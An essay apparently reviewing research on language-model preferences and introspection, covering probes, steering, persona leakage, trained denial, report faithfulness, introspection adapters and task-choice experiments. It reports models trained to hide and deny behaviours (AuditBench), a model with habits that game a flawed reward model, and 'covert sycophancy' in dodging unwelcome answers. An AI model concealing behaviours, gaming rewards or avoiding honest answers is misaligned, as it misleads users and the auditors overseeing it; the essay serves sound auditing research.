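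The assigned identity affected practical judgments as well as word associations. GPT-4o rated the safety of a medical chatbot for a hospital on a seven-point scale. When told it was ChatGPT, it gave a GPT-based chatbot 4.77 and a Gemini-based one 4.61. When told it was Gemini, it gave them 4.57 and 5.12. In 20 of 24 such comparisons, which also covered job candidates and security software, the model gave a significantly higher rating to the option associated with its assigned identity. Most of the differences were small, but a hospital that relied on the advice would get a different answer because of one sentence telling the model its name.

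### Looking for the preference inside the model

Choices alone can't show whether a model playing two characters uses one internal process or two. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked inside Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They repeatedly had it choose which of two tasks to do, drawing the tasks from a pool of 6,000, and used the choices to score each task. They then trained a linear probe, a formula that predicts a task's score from a weighted sum of the numbers inside the network after it has read the task. On new tasks, the predictions correlated at 0.87 with the scores.

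The researchers trained this probe without a persona prompt, so it learned from the choices of the default assistant. They then told Gemma to be other characters, including a mathematician with no patience for creative writing, a slacker who avoids effort, and Damien Kross, who enjoys cruelty. They had picked these characters from a larger group by measuring each one's preferences and leaving out those whose choices were too similar. The splitting procedure also needs characters with different preferences. An experimenter who used only kings and noblemen might see a liking for grand halls and wrongly conclude that the model wants them for everyone.

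When Gemma played Kross, the probe's predictions from Gemma's internal activity had a correlation of +0.24 with Kross's preferences. A probe that had only stored what the assistant likes should have failed here, because Kross's preferences had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's. The researchers trained similar probes on the other characters and tested each one on all the rest. In all 42 combinations, the probe predicted better than the similarity between the two characters' preferences would suggest.

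They also tested whether this internal signal affects choices. While the model read two tasks, they added the probe's pattern to its activity for one task and subtracted it for the other, a technique called steering. Averaged over six characters, the model picked a task about 5 percent of the time under strong steering against it and about 95 percent of the time under strong steering in favour of it. Steering even made Kross choose harmless tasks, so the pattern doesn't simply make the model follow its persona prompt more closely.

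Gemma's characters therefore have different preferences but share some of the internal processes used to choose. Part of the network's activity seems to represent how good an option is for whichever character is choosing, and it rises for different tasks when that character is Kross than when it is the assistant. If the same is true of choices between condos, having the model choose as Macbeth could show how it turns an evaluation into a decision, but not which condo the assistant would want.

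The sharing is far from complete, and a correlation of 0.24 is low. When the researchers used a probe trained on one character to predict another's preferences, its predictions matched the first character's preferences more closely (an average correlation of 0.67) than the second's (0.43). Steering also failed on the other model they studied, Qwen 3.5 122B, at least with the methods they tried.

Gilg and colleagues also looked for a fixed preference underlying all the characters. If one existed and resembled the assistant's, a probe's errors should lean towards the assistant's preferences. After adjusting for the two characters involved in each test, they found that the errors somewhat resembled the assistant's preferences, but resembled the mathematician's slightly more and two other characters' about as much. This counts against the assistant's preferences underlying every character Gemma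 plays, but doesn't rule out an underlying preference that this kind of probe can't detect.

### The assistant as one persona among many

So far, "the model's own preference" has meant roughly what the model chooses when nobody tells it to be someone else. If Marks and colleagues are right that the Assistant is a character, that choice shows only one character's preference. They think it makes sense to attribute goals and preferences to the Assistant, but they are warier of attributing them to the network that produces it.

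The model therefore still answers a first-person question about condos as a character. The "own" and "other" preferences belong to two characters that the same network plays, the Assistant by default and Macbeth on request. Whether Macbeth's choices show the model's own preferences then becomes the narrower question of whether the Assistant's preferences affect how the model plays Macbeth.

An experiment by Marks and colleagues suggests that they could. They wrote a message in which a user promises to flip a coin and give Claude Sonnet 4.5 a harmless probability problem if it lands heads, or a request to help poison a city's water if it lands tails. The message breaks off just before the result, and the model continues it. Since the model is writing the user's words, it has no obvious reason to favour either result, yet it continued with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent.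 Across 50 versions with different tasks, and with heads and tails swapped, it tended to give a higher probability to the result that led to the task Claude prefers. Before post-training, the model usually gave each result a probability of about 50 percent.

So post-training can make the Assistant's preferences affect text that the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing. Marks and colleagues call one possible explanation persona leakage: the Assistant's traits become more likely in everything the model writes, perhaps including its other characters. The test compared some of Claude's favourite tasks with some of those it most dislikes. A mild preference about ceilings, if the Assistant has one, might not show up in Macbeth's choices.

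The comparison with the earlier model also suggests a fifth step for splitting weights, which is to check whether they were there before post-training. Most of what a model knows about condo buyers comes from pretraining, so extra weight on ceilings that is already there before post-training could easily be common sense. Leakage from the Assistant becomes more plausible if the extra weight appears only afterwards, for Macbeth and Thor as well as in the first person.

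Marks and colleagues set out several views of what, if anything, lies behind the Assistant. At one extreme, the network is an alien agent that plays the Assistant and could distort any character for its own ends, as an actor playing Hamlet might have him argue for higher actors' pay. On that view, if some consideration carried weight in every character's choices, that would be a clue to the agent's own preferences. At the other extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs characters and has no preferences of its own. In between, a simple mechanism might choose which character to play, for example whichever keeps the user talking, but have no other aims.

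The evidence doesn't settle whose preferences the choices show. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem without the usual chat format, it continued the text as if it were part of a computer file, as a model without post-training might. It didn't write a poem or pursue any visible goal, which is evidence against an agent with strong aims of its own. Gilg and colleagues didn't find a common preference, which is weaker evidence against such an agent. But the coin test is evidence against the view that a post-trained model only predicts text.

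There is also reason to doubt that the Assistant is just one more character, because it comes from extensive training that altered the network itself, whereas Macbeth comes from a line in the prompt. Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen to be a sadist. A probe for the default assistant's preferences was almost useless on the sadist (a correlation of −0.10), as was the sadist's probe on the assistant (+0.05). A character built into the network by training may therefore have its own representation of preferences. However, a probe for the default assistant did work on eleven characters that other researchers had trained into a smaller Llama model, so the result may depend on the model or the kind of training.

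The persona account also offers an odd explanation for trained denial. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. A developer trains it to say it knows nothing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to make Alice lie, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, in which case no character is lying. In the same way, a model that says "I have no preferences" and then picks the condo with high ceilings every time might have switched characters between the denial and the choices. The choices would then show the preferences of a different character from the one who truthfully denied having any.

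## Testing whether the report comes from the process that makes the choice

Suppose a model fine-tuned on Macbeth's choices picks condos with low ceilings and, when asked, correctly reports a weight of −30 on ceiling height. It may still have produced that number without using anything that affects its choices. Similarly, someone may never notice himself interrupting others and know about the habit only from his sister.

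Atkinson and colleagues therefore distinguish two properties of a report. A report is faithful if it matches the behaviour it describes, and grounded if the process it describes helps to cause the report. They reserve the word "introspection" for reports with both properties. The correlations that Plunkett and colleagues found between reported and learned weights measure only faithfulness.

Grounding matters most when nobody can check the report. Suppose a developer later fine-tunes the model again, and it now picks high ceilings for Macbeth. Its report should change too if it depends on whatever drives the model's choices, but a model reciting a description it stored earlier could keep reporting −30. An auditor who trusted that report because earlier ones were accurate would be wrong about how the model now chooses.

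### Cached self-knowledge

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers inside the network that determine its output. The training examples for Macbeth reward only the right letter, but the adjustments may also change parts of the network that don't pick the letter. Training might also store the fact that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings, which the model could later recite just as it recites that he is Thane of Glamis. Plunkett and colleagues accept that this kind of cached self-knowledge could explain their result.

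At least three arrangements would produce the same accurate report:

- The model chooses using one set of parameters and reports from a separate description of Macbeth's tastes.
- The model looks up the same stored information about Macbeth when it chooses and when it reports.
- The model represents how it is weighing the attributes as it compares two condos, and reports from that representation.

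With a separate description, the report is faithful but not grounded. Shared information makes the report grounded, though the model may not be observing itself at all. Only the last arrangement resembles what people usually mean by introspection. The original experiment can't distinguish the three arrangements because it compares numbers the model outputs, and all three can produce the same numbers.

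### Privileged access and second-order computation

Singh and colleagues propose two conditions that a test must meet to show introspection in a strong sense. One is privileged access, where the report depends on internal states and the input alone doesn't give the answer away. A model would fail this condition if it based its report of liking large condos on what most buyers like.

The other condition is second-order computation, which means the model must produce its report from a representation about another of its representations. Singh and colleagues compare this to reflection in programming. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. Like an ordinary program, a model could subtract points for high ceilings without representing that it does so.

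They call the character experiment "the most carefully controlled positive result in this literature". They think its random weights and separate contexts control well for privileged access, but add that this access is privileged only compared with someone who sees a single prompt. An outsider who collects many of the model's choices can also estimate the weights, as the experimenters did.

It is unclear whether the experiment meets the second-order condition, because a model that retrieves a stored fact would give the same reports as one that monitors its choices. Singh and colleagues also distinguish abilities a model already has from those it gains through fine-tuning. Training on accurate reports, as in the later part of the character experiment, might give the model a mechanism that works only for that task.

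An experiment by Singh and colleagues shows how a report can be accurate for the wrong reason. Lindsey (2025), a researcher at Anthropic, had added a concept directly to Claude's internal activity and found that the model sometimes detected the change. Singh and colleagues repeated the test on open models and added trials in which they left the internal activity alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with the concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported these trials as internal interventions too. Neither model could reliably distinguish the two even when "manipulated prompt" was offered as a separate answer, so the models may have detected only that something was unusual.

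Singh and colleagues say they have no direct test for second-order computation, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another. They suggest looking for signs such as the model using the supposed self-representation for other purposes, like deciding how confidently to answer. But auditors may not need this condition to be met. If the same stored information drives both the choice and the report, auditors can use the report as a warning about the choice even if the model never represents itself as choosing.

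### Predicting oneself better than an outsider can

Binder and colleagues had earlier tested privileged access in *Looking Inward* (2024). They fine-tuned one model to predict properties of its own replies, and a second model to predict properties of the first model's replies. If the second model has learned from the same behaviour and still predicts less well, the first model seems to know something about itself that its past behaviour didn't reveal.

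GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 70B each predicted their own behaviour on new tasks better than the outsider did. Their confidence also matched their accuracy more closely than the outsider's did. Binder and colleagues considered whether the models might have memorized facts about themselves before the experiment, or whether the outsider needed more examples.

Later researchers have questioned how much this advantage shows. Singh and colleagues point out that a model could simulate its reply internally and read off the property in question. An outsider can't run that simulation, so the model would have privileged access without needing to represent its own processing. Song and colleagues (2025) argue that beating one outsider is too weak a test, and that a model should be more reliable than any method available to a third party that takes no more computation. In a separate study of judgments about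 language, Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) found that the apparent advantage of self-report came largely from how similar the models were to each other. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, other models' answers predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did, which also counts against a general advantage.

Simulation is a less plausible explanation for reports of attribute weights. A model can simulate one choice by computing one answer, but a weight of −30 summarizes many choices. To get that weight by simulation, the model would have to go through a range of condos and work out what its choices had in common before writing its first number. It seems more likely that the model draws on information already stored about Macbeth. That leaves open whether its choices draw on the same information.

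### When accurate reports appear

Atkinson and colleagues, including Plunkett, looked for the answer inside open models. They repeated the character experiment on five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. They left the original parameters unchanged and trained an adapter, a small set of extra parameters attached to the model's layers. Because everything the model learned about the characters is in the adapter, an experimenter can remove parts of the adapter and see what changes.

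All five model sizes learned to choose well, with correlations of about 0.9 between learned and target weights, but their reports were much less accurate. Before the training, the larger models' reports had matched their choices moderately well. Training on random weights changed the choices, and the reports stopped matching them. Only the 32-billion-parameter model's reports began to match its choices again, and they did so no better than before the training.

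The researchers then tried 15 combinations of training settings on this largest model and kept the best one. They saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, as training progressed:

| Correlation | After 1,000 training steps | After 3,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Learned weights with target weights | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Reported weights with learned weights | about 0.25 | 0.83 |

None of the training examples asked the model to report preferences. The model learned to choose as Macbeth would long before it could describe his preferences, and then its reports improved sharply while its choices improved only a little. The researchers selected the settings partly for the accuracy of the reports, so such training can achieve 0.83 but may not usually do so.

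The timing also depended on whether Atkinson and colleagues let the model reason before answering. When they did, its reports stayed comparatively accurate throughout training, with no early collapse. The information may therefore have been available all along, in a form that the model needed several steps to use. Or the model may have used the reasoning to work through choices and infer the weights from them. They evaluated only one training run this way.

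They also repeated the experiment on two sizes of Google's Gemma 4. Of 15 training runs, only those on the larger model, which has 31 billion parameters, combined good choices with faithful reports. In those runs, the reports improved together with the choices, so the delay seen in Qwen3 doesn't always occur.

### Finding where the preferences are stored

Qwen3 32B processes text through a stack of 64 layers, each of which works on the output of the layer below. To find out which layers held the characters' preferences, Atkinson and colleagues used ablation, which means removing part of a system to see what stops working. They removed the adapter from the bottom layer, then from the bottom two, and so on up the stack, and then did the same from the top down. After each removal, they measured how closely the choices and the reports still followed the target weights.

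In the checkpoint with faithful reports, the important layers were five or six layers lower than in the one with unfaithful reports. The researchers suggest that the model already has some mechanism for putting information into words, and that this mechanism can use a preference only if it is available early enough. A dislike of high ceilings that enters near the top layer could still change the answer from "A" to "B", but it would be too late for the model to report it as a number.

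This comparison shows only that storage in earlier layers and faithful reports occurred together. To test whether the location makes a difference, the researchers restricted it in Qwen3 14B, which has 40 layers and had failed to report faithfully when they trained adapters on all of them. This time they trained adapters on only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers and left the rest unchanged. The model's reports became markedly more faithful, and its choices still followed the target weights, with correlations of at least 0.75.

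Training fewer layers also means training fewer parameters, which might itself have made the reports more accurate. The researchers therefore froze the lowest layers instead and trained the others. The correlation between reports and choices was then roughly zero or below, however many layers the researchers froze. This is the best evidence in the study that location matters, because changing where the model could store the preferences changed the accuracy of its reports.

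The experiment may also help explain why the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters tended to report the opposite of what they chose. The 14-billion-parameter model did the same when the researchers let it store preferences in its later layers. They speculate that training can create an early representation that supports accurate reports and a late one that doesn't, and that the smaller models have only the late one. This doesn't explain why their reports were reversed rather than random. A reversed report is worse for an auditor than a random one because it consistently points to the wrong conclusion, and the auditor would need to see the choices to discover the reversal.

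### Comparing the parts used for choosing and reporting

Atkinson and colleagues next tested whether a model uses the same parts of its adapter to choose and to report. For each character, which neither checkpoint had seen, they trained two small adapters on the same choices, one on top of the early checkpoint and one on top of the late one. They kept 32 pairs in which both adapters chose well but only the one on the late checkpoint reported faithfully.

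They then used attribution patching, a method for estimating how much each part of a network contributes to an output. It works roughly as follows:

1. Turn the adapter up gradually, from having no effect to having its full effect.
2. At each level, calculate how sensitive the model's answer is to each part of the adapter.
3. Combine these results into a score for each part.
4. Do this once for the letter the model chooses and once for the numbers in its report.

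This gives two lists of scores, which the researchers compared by cosine similarity. The measure is 1 if the lists are proportional to each other and 0 if they have nothing in common. Take an invented adapter with only three parts, whose scores for choosing are 4, 1 and 0. If the scores for reporting are 3, 2 and 0, the similarity is

(4 × 3 + 1 × 2 + 0 × 0) / √(17 × 13) ≈ 0.94.

If the scores for reporting are 0, 1 and 4, it is only about 0.06, because the model relies mainly on different parts for the two tasks.

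The average similarity was 0.34 for the adapters with faithful reports and 0.08 for the others, and the 95 percent interval for the difference ran from 0.16 to 0.36. The most important layer for reporting was the 38th in both groups. For choosing, it was the 38th in the faithful group and the 49th in the unfaithful group. When the researchers repeated the comparison on ten pairs without selecting for clear contrasts, the difference in similarity was 0.21, so the selection doesn't explain most of the original difference.

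Attribution scores are only estimates, so Atkinson and colleagues checked them by intervening on the adapters. They ranked the blocks of parameters in an adapter by their importance for one task, switched on only the top few, and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the *other* task returned. Faithful adapters needed 8 to 12 times fewer blocks than unfaithful ones to recover the same share of the effect. Even randomly chosen blocks worked better in the faithful adapters. The researchers interpret this as a further sign that the two tasks share parameters, but it means some of the advantage doesn't depend on picking the right blocks.

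### How much this shows about grounding

These results count against the idea that the faithful models relied entirely on a separate description of each character. Some parts of the models affected both tasks, and switching on the parts that mattered for one task helped restore the other. Shared information about the character fits these results best of the three arrangements. That would make the reports grounded, but it wouldn't satisfy Singh and colleagues' second-order condition, because a model can use one stored fact in two tasks without representing how it uses that fact.

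The evidence is less direct than it looks, because the study compares accurate reports with inaccurate ones. To show that the similarity score detects grounding, an experimenter would need to compare accurate reports that are grounded with accurate reports that aren't. The experimenter could produce ungrounded but accurate reports by training a model on Macbeth's choices and separately on written statements of his weights, while making sure the model stored the two in different parts of the network. A low score for this model would be much stronger evidence that the score measures grounding.

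Atkinson and colleagues call a model that reports accurately through an ungrounded mechanism a "correct confabulator", and suggest that some of their faithful adapters with low similarity might be examples. Similarity scores varied widely within the faithful group and overlapped with those in the other group. So although the method can tell groups of models apart, a low score is weak evidence about a single model.

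The two groups differed in training as well as in their reports, because one was built on a checkpoint trained for 2,000 more steps. A second comparison avoided this problem by using only the early checkpoint, which described some of its 100 characters more faithfully than others. Similarity was slightly higher for the characters it described more faithfully, but the correlation was only 0.20, with a 95 percent interval that nearly included zero (0.01 to 0.38).

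Within these limits, the study shows that a model trained only on choices can learn to report a character's preferences, and it gives some evidence that the report and the choices share a cause. It doesn't test the assistant's own preferences, because every prompt named a character and the experimenters had put in every preference they looked for. Their method also compares the parts of an adapter, whereas any preference the model already had about condos would be spread through its original parameters, along with the effects of any training to deny having one.

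### Models choosing by their own preferences

Freedman and Toni did not fine-tune their models on the choices the models made. The regression predicted about 80 percent of these choices, but it agreed with the models about which attribute mattered most only 61 percent of the time. Their further tests help show what went wrong in the other 39 percent.

Some of the mismatches were close calls. If safety and efficacy contribute almost equally to a choice of drug, a model that names the wrong one has made only a small mistake. The model's answer differed from the regression result 42 percent of the time in the quarter of cases where the top two attributes were closest, and 11 percent of the time in the quarter where they were furthest apart.

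Freedman and Toni took 314 cases in which the model's report and the regression disagreed about which attribute drove the choice, and deleted the information about one attribute from the prompt. The model's choice changed in 59 percent of cases when they deleted the attribute the regression had identified, and in 36 percent when they deleted the one the model had named. The named attribute was therefore often relevant, but the regression was better at finding the one that mattered more. At least some of the reports were wrong about what drove the choice, and the regression's simplifications don't fully explain the disagreements.

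Another of their results tests grounding more directly. They asked a model to choose and name an attribute in the same answer. In a fresh context, they also asked it to score how decisive each attribute was, without asking for a choice. The highest-scoring attribute matched the regression's in 61.3 percent of cases, almost exactly the same rate as when the model had just chosen. If the reports drew on some trace of the choice, the match rate should have been higher right after the model made it.

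On average it didn't, although the model may have worked out its choice internally while scoring the attributes. The study also didn't test whether another model could pick the deciding attribute equally often just by knowing what usually matters in a drug. If it could, there would be no reason to credit the first model with special knowledge of itself.

### Stated and inferred costs in medical decisions

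In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared stated and inferred preferences in decisions under uncertainty. They gave information about a patient to four models from 2025 and asked them to diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. The preferences are how much weight the model gives to avoiding a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral.

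As with Guala's two pizza eaters, we can't infer these preferences from choices alone. A model that rules out heart disease might care little about missing it, or might think the patient almost certainly doesn't have it. Yamin and colleagues therefore asked each model separately for the probability of illness, then estimated the weight on each kind of error that best explained its decisions given those probabilities.

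In this invented case, the model puts the probability of illness at 5 percent. A false alarm costs 1 and a deferral costs 0.5.

| Action | Expected cost if a missed illness costs 5 | Expected cost if a missed illness costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnose the illness | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Rule it out | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Defer | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A model that minimizes expected loss should rule the illness out if missing it carries a loss of 5, but defer if the loss is 20. If the model states a loss of 20 and then rules the illness out, its statement doesn't match its decision.

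Yamin and colleagues asked the models for their costs twice, once in general and once for a specific patient. They then calculated how often each set of costs would have led to the decision the model made.

| Model | Costs stated in general | Costs stated for a specific patient | Costs inferred from decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% |
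| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |

The stated costs did worse for every model, though for Llama the difference almost disappeared when it had a patient to consider. All the models tended to exaggerate how much worse they considered a missed illness than a false alarm. They may have been stating what a careful doctor ought to think, much as Blandfort and Pawar's models seemed to answer questions about their behaviour by stating a policy.

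The comparison favours the inferred costs because Yamin and colleagues chose them to fit the decisions. A high figure also doesn't always indicate a finely balanced preference. In some medical tasks the models deferred almost every time, and a very low cost for deferring is enough to predict that.

The models may not have had a single set of costs to report. When the researchers added the model's own earlier probability estimate to the prompt, the inferred costs changed substantially, and the model behaved as if deferring had become more costly, even though the prompt didn't mention costs. GPT-5 with high reasoning then acted as its new inferred costs implied in every case. A report that was accurate for one version of the question would therefore have been wrong for the other, even if the model had perfect access to how it decided each time.

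Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that their method describes only behaviour and doesn't show what inside the model produces it. They found that the stated costs were often unfaithful. It hardly matters whether an unfaithful report comes from the process that makes the choice, because a report that describes the decisions wrongly is of little use either way.

### Training one adapter to report on many models

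Plunkett and colleagues improved their models' reports by training the models on correct reports, but each model learned to describe only itself. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to train a way of reporting that would also work in other models. They made hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B and fine-tuned each to have a known behaviour, such as mentioning tidal pools whatever the topic. Some copies followed a simple rule for choosing, such as always buying the cheapest home.

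Shenoy and colleagues then trained a single adapter on all these copies. With the adapter attached, each copy had to describe its own behaviour when asked a general question about its habits. The correct answer was different for every copy, so the adapter couldn't succeed by learning one description. In a further round of training, the researchers taught it to prefer accurate descriptions to plausible but false ones.

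They tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours. A team that included three of the same researchers had trained these models not to admit what they do. With ten guesses per model, an automated investigator that could use the adapter identified the behaviour 59 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for the next-best tool. The adapter produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models. So models trained to deny a behaviour often still had enough information to describe it, which makes it more plausible that a model trained to say "I have no preferences" could also describe some preferences.

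Shenoy and colleagues think the adapter mostly brings out knowledge the model already has. On a smaller model, a minimal adapter attached to one layer achieved 69 percent of the full adapter's performance. An adapter that small has little room to store descriptions, so much of the content probably came from the model. But this doesn't show that the reports are grounded, because the adapter might detect traces that fine-tuning leaves in the network and connect them with a description, without using the process that produces the behaviour. The researchers tried to remove incidental clues from the training data, and they don't claim that the adapter gives models introspection in Binder and colleagues' sense.

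Reports made with the adapter can also miss the reason behind a behaviour. One test model had learned dozens of habits that all served to get high scores from a flawed reward model. It reported 16 of 52 habits with the adapter and two without it, but it never mentioned the scores. Similarly, a model might correctly report that it picks condos with low ceilings and wide halls without reporting what makes it favour both.

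Finding native preferences would be harder still, because the adapter learns to report what fine-tuning has added to a model. Shenoy and colleagues tested this with two behaviours that were already in the model before they trained an adapter on it. With the adapter, the model described these behaviours in 8 and 10 percent of its answers, compared with 22 and 26 percent when the behaviours were added after the adapter was trained. Without an adapter, it never described them. This is some evidence that the method can detect behaviours a model had from the start. But the adapter also produced many false reports, especially on the original Llama model, where it often described behaviours from its training examples. If it led an ordinary Llama to say that it always buys the cheapest home, an experimenter would still have to check by having the model choose between homes.

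## Checking the result against choices that have consequences

An experimenter can let a model choose between two tasks and then make it do the one it chose, whereas a model never has to live in the condo it picks. This is another way to avoid a model's trained denial that it has preferences, because the prompt "Pick a task and complete it" doesn't ask whether it has any. The prompt also doesn't need a character such as Macbeth for the model to choose for.

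### What a model has at stake

A hypothetical answer doesn't affect what a person gets, so someone who prefers cake but wants to seem healthy can say they prefer salad. If the experimenter serves whatever they name, that answer gets them salad instead of cake. Economists therefore trust real choices more, and they call a procedure incentive-compatible if people do best by choosing what they actually prefer.

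Wang and colleagues apply this reasoning to models. A model has no use for money, so they treat the task itself as the stake. A model that answers "A" has to spend the rest of its reply on task A.

The comparison with the diner assumes that one task can be better or worse for a model than another, as cake and salad can be for the person eating them. Nobody knows whether that is true. If it isn't, the model loses nothing by choosing the "wrong" task. A model might also try to please the experimenter by choosing the task it thinks they want it to do, even when it will have to do that task.

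The design is still useful in practice because it measures which work a model takes on, and that matters to users whether or not the model has anything to gain. Wang and colleagues also argue that a model's suspicion of being tested is less of a problem with this design, because the model must do the task anyway and most of their pairs have no obviously right answer.

### Twenty models choosing their own work

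Wang and colleagues tested twenty models from ten developers, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in three experiments.

| The model chose between | Choices per model | What it then did |
|---|---|---|
| A shorter and a longer version of the same task | 900 | Completed the version it chose |
| Two questions, most of them from the website Quora | 900 | Answered the question it chose |
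| Two professional tasks from different industries | 720 | Began the task it chose |

To save money, the researchers cut off the professional tasks after 300 tokens, or a few paragraphs. The models didn't know this when they chose. Only the first experiment avoided the word "prefer". In the other two, the researchers asked which option the model would prefer but required it to put "A" or "B" on the first line, which left it little room to deny having preferences.

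The researchers converted the choices into scores with a Bradley–Terry model. This gives every option a score, and the further one option's score is above another's, the more likely the model is to choose it. They used the Elo scale familiar from chess, on which

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(score of A − score of B) / 400)).

A lead of 400 points therefore means odds of 10 to 1. To correct for the order of the options, they added a term for how much each model favoured whichever option came first. For Llama 3.3 70B choosing between professional tasks, this term was 964 points, or odds of about 257 to 1. The correction can't do much for a model with such a strong bias, because it so rarely chose the task listed second that its choices contain little information about the tasks. The models that reasoned before answering usually had much smaller order biases.

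The first experiment had three tedious tasks (converting temperatures, converting numbers to Roman numerals and sorting words alphabetically) and three creative ones (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms). The longer version of each task had twice as many items as the shorter one, for example 160 temperatures instead of 80.

A model might choose the shorter version just to write less, so the researchers compared tedious and creative tasks that needed the same amount of text. Models usually chose the shorter version more often when the work was tedious. This gap tended to be larger in more capable models. The correlation between capability and the size of the gap was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason first and 0.58 among the nine that don't. With so few models, the second figure could easily be due to chance.

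**Unwelcome answers.** The researchers also estimated how much each of 15 features of the questions affected the choice. Questions scored 310 points lower when the asker was unlikely to welcome an honest answer. If two questions differed only in this feature, a model would choose the one with the likely unwelcome answer about 14 percent of the time. Obscene wording lowered the score by 463 points, and a high potential to help raised it by 204.

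Wang and colleagues call avoiding unwelcome answers "covert sycophancy". They think models that no longer flatter users may instead say nothing when the truth would be unflattering. But in every trial the model had to leave one of the two questions unanswered, and real users don't usually offer it an easier question. The experiment doesn't show whether a model would dodge the uncomfortable question or soften its answer if it were asked only that question.

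Each model also labelled the features itself, so these estimates depend partly on the models' own judgments. The models agreed only moderately on the labels (0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). When the researchers instead used the most common label for each question, the overall pattern stayed the same, but the effects of uncomfortable truth and obscenity changed more than most.

### Are the preferences a product of training?

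Wang and colleagues call many of these preferences emergent, meaning that training objectives don't easily explain them. Developers have no commercial reason to teach a model to avoid tedious work, since users want help with it and developers earn money by providing that help. The researchers also see no obvious reason for models to dislike real estate tasks, which ranked last among the nine industries.

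Their most striking example is what they call leisure. They let models choose what to write about, then had another model invent Quora-style questions that would elicit similar text. One essay on fungi led to a casual question about why scientists were only now discovering "all this cool stuff" about them. Nearly every model preferred answering the invented questions to any category of real ones, including troubleshooting requests, even though developers train models heavily on coding.

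These findings are good evidence that models have preferences nobody intended, but weaker evidence that training didn't cause them, because training can have effects its designers didn't want. Wang and colleagues suggest that unwelcome answers arose this way. People who rated replies may have rewarded flattery, and later attempts to remove it may only have changed its form.

The avoidance of tedious work could also be a side effect of training models to be accurate. A model that converts each temperature correctly 99 percent of the time has about a 45 percent chance of making no mistakes on a list of 80 and a 20 percent chance on a list of 160. A model that has learned to avoid mistakes should choose the shorter list, but it has no such reason to write fewer metaphors, because a metaphor can't be wrong in the same way. However, more capable models avoid tedious work more even though they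 make fewer mistakes. This counts against the explanation, though these models might also be better at anticipating their mistakes. An experimenter could test the explanation by adding a tedious task that models almost never get wrong, such as copying out a list of words.

Real estate may have ranked low for reasons mostly unrelated to the industry. Some professional tasks came with files that the model would see only after choosing, and an industry whose tasks relied heavily on these files could rank low as a result. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that features correlated with their labels might explain the preferences. The leisure questions have a similar problem, because many could be read as requests to explain a concept, which was the models' favourite kind of real question.

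The most helpful test would be to give a model the same choices before and after post-training. Wang and colleagues had no pretrained models for comparison. If a pretrained model already avoided sorting words, the likely source would be human writing, in which people often complain about tedious work. Human writing could also explain why the twenty models ranked the kinds of question so similarly, with a typical correlation of 0.79 between two models. But developers also post-train their models in similar ways, so the agreement alone can't show which source is more likely.

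### Task preferences in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic reports tests of its models' task preferences in some of its system cards, the documents it publishes about new models. According to Wang and colleagues, the cards for Claude 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos cover five characteristics of a task: how harmful, helpful, difficult and urgent it is, and how much agency it gives the model.

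In the Claude 4 card, Claude Opus 4's strongest preference was against harmful tasks, such as designing a deadly virus. It had a weaker preference for tasks that let it write freely and a slight one for easier tasks. Anthropic found no measurable preference for particular topics or for kinds of work such as coding. Wang and colleagues did find such preferences, but they tested other models on a different set of tasks, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

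Anthropic trains its models to be averse to harm, so the result is mainly a check that the training worked. It is less useful for finding preferences that nobody intended. A developer that tests only its own models also can't tell whether other developers' models share a preference.

A small independent test used twelve tasks from the Claude 4 card to compare GPT-5 mini with Claude Haiku 4.5. In one version, the models answered in their own words, and another model worked out which task they had chosen. In the other, they had to return one of the two options in a fixed format. The experimenter set the score for "Do nothing" to zero, so a positive score meant that a model preferred the task to doing nothing.

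Every task's score had the same sign in both models and both formats, but the sizes often differed substantially. Part of the reason is that when the models could answer freely, they frequently refused to choose between two tasks they disliked, which made those scores less certain. For some tasks, the difference between formats was too large for this to explain. An experimenter could therefore conclude from either format that Haiku is averse to designing a virus, but shouldn't say how averse without naming the format.

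The agreement in sign is also weaker evidence than it seems. Five of the twelve tasks were obviously harmful and most of the others were pleasant creative exercises, so almost any post-trained assistant would produce the same signs. Neither model had to do the task it chose. The test shows how much the answer format matters, and there is no reason to think that requiring the models to do their chosen tasks would remove this effect.

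### What models say they like and where they go

In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) compared the two kinds of evidence directly. They first asked three Claude models what they would like to talk about, using three wordings 100 times each. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 often named consciousness and understanding, while Sonnet 3.7 more often named AI and creativity.

They then put each model in a text-based environment with four rooms, each containing 20 letters. One room's letters were about the model's stated interests. The other three contained coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. After a tour, the model could move between rooms, read letters and reply to them, or wait.

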